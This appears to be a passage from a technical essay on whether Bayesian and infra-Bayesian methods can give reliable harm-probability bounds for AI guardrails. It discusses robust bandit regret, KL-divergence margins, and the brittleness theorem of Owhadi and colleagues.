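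Aryal and colleagues built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a choice between two actions. One gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but the agent didn't know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 70 percent action also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case without assigning a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent lost by not following the best policy for that world.

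| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but it hurt performance substantially when nearly all worlds were safe. Both agents knew that risky worlds were possible and how those worlds worked, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a hypothesis is missing. A Bayesian agent with a pessimistic enough prior did just as well. The implementation also handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems without long-term consequences.

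*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) proves stronger mathematical results for a related problem. A learner repeatedly chooses an action, and an adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true partial hypothesis allows. The target is the best reward that someone who knew this hypothesis could guarantee. For a class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, the paper gives an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall from this target over T rounds grows roughly like √T. It also shows that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them is unlikely.

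This usefully weakens realizability, because the class must contain a true partial hypothesis but not a correct description of the whole world. The result is still far from a safety bound. Suppose a catastrophe reduces reward by one unit, and the learner's chosen action causes a catastrophe once every 100,000 rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a shortfall of √T would allow this to continue for 10 billion rounds, with 100,000 catastrophes. Increasing the penalty for a catastrophe doesn't solve the problem, because the bound also grows with the range of rewards.

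The algorithm also learns by trying actions. It chooses the action with the highest guaranteed reward under its current, optimistic estimate of what the constraints allow. A guardrail, however, would have to reject a dangerous action before the agent tries it. A useful safety theorem would need to limit the probability of harm from each permitted action, including during learning, and show that the class contains a true partial hypothesis that makes some prediction about the harm.

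Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove a bound that holds even if the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth. Their set of models, like the credible set, shrinks as the posterior becomes concentrated, so they take the worst case over every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the models in the set. If that fixed divergence is at least as large as the closest hypothesis's divergence from the truth, the final estimate can't be too low.

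Suppose A's ordinary forecasts are exact, so its total divergence is 0.000082 nats. A margin of that size raises its estimate from 1 in a billion to the correct 1 in 100,000. A margin of 0.00001 nats raises it only to about 1 in 640,000, which is six times too low. Since nobody knows the true divergence, designers would have to guess the margin. A generous margin also acts much like a harm floor, because a margin of 0.001 nats raises even an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ to about 1 in 35,000.

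### When a tiny change to the model changes the answer

A harm floor of 1 in 100,000 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.00001, yet it raises A's harm estimate 10,000-fold. An equally small change could reverse this correction, and ordinary data would barely distinguish the two versions. Owhadi and colleagues proved a more extreme result about how small changes can affect a posterior.

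Their brittleness theorem concerns arbitrarily small changes to a model, as measured by total variation. If the data are continuous and measured precisely enough, some such change can move the posterior estimate of any chosen quantity, such as the probability of exceeding a dangerous level, to either end of the range that the original model allows. The theorem holds for any number of observations, and collecting more at the same precision doesn't prevent this.

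One of their examples uses a single measurement of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model has a parameter θ that runs from 0 to 1, with higher values putting more probability near 1. After the measurement, the estimated mean is 0.5. The altered model is almost identical, but in a tiny interval around 0.5 it divides the probability density by a billion for every θ below 0.999. The measurement then makes those values very improbable, and the estimated mean jumps to nearly 1.

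One objection is that someone would have to place the gap exactly where the measurement falls. Owhadi and colleagues reply that people doing this kind of sensitivity analysis always look for the worst prior after seeing the data. Their reply defends the theorem as a statement about the worst case, but it doesn't show that such a prior is likely in practice. They accept that worst-case bounds aren't the only measure of robustness.

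Another objection is that the altered model makes the observed data absurdly improbable. The reply is to require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor of c of a reference value. In the accompanying example, the learner estimates the chance of exceeding 0.75, and the highest possible estimate before seeing the data is 0.5. If c is 1, the data can't favour any hypothesis, so the estimate can't change. If c is 2, the highest possible estimate rises to 0.8, and if c is 10, it rises to 0.99. If the allowed factor is 1.01 for each observation, the highest possible estimate is 0.88 after 100 observations and more than 0.99 after 300. The learner can learn only if hypotheses give the data different probabilities, but those differences also leave room for instability.

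The theorem doesn't apply when the set of possible outcomes is finite, such as coin tosses with a yes-or-no harm record. Bayesian conclusions are also robust if only finitely many features of the true distribution are unknown. Measuring changes to the model by KL divergence restores one kind of stability, but the computer's approximation of the posterior would then have to be accurate by that measure too.

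Owhadi and colleagues suggest that limited information may call for coarser models instead of more elaborate ones. A guardrail could apply this by sorting actions into a few broad groups and recording only whether each action caused harm. The estimates would be stable, but a dangerous action in a mostly safe group would get the group's low harm probability.
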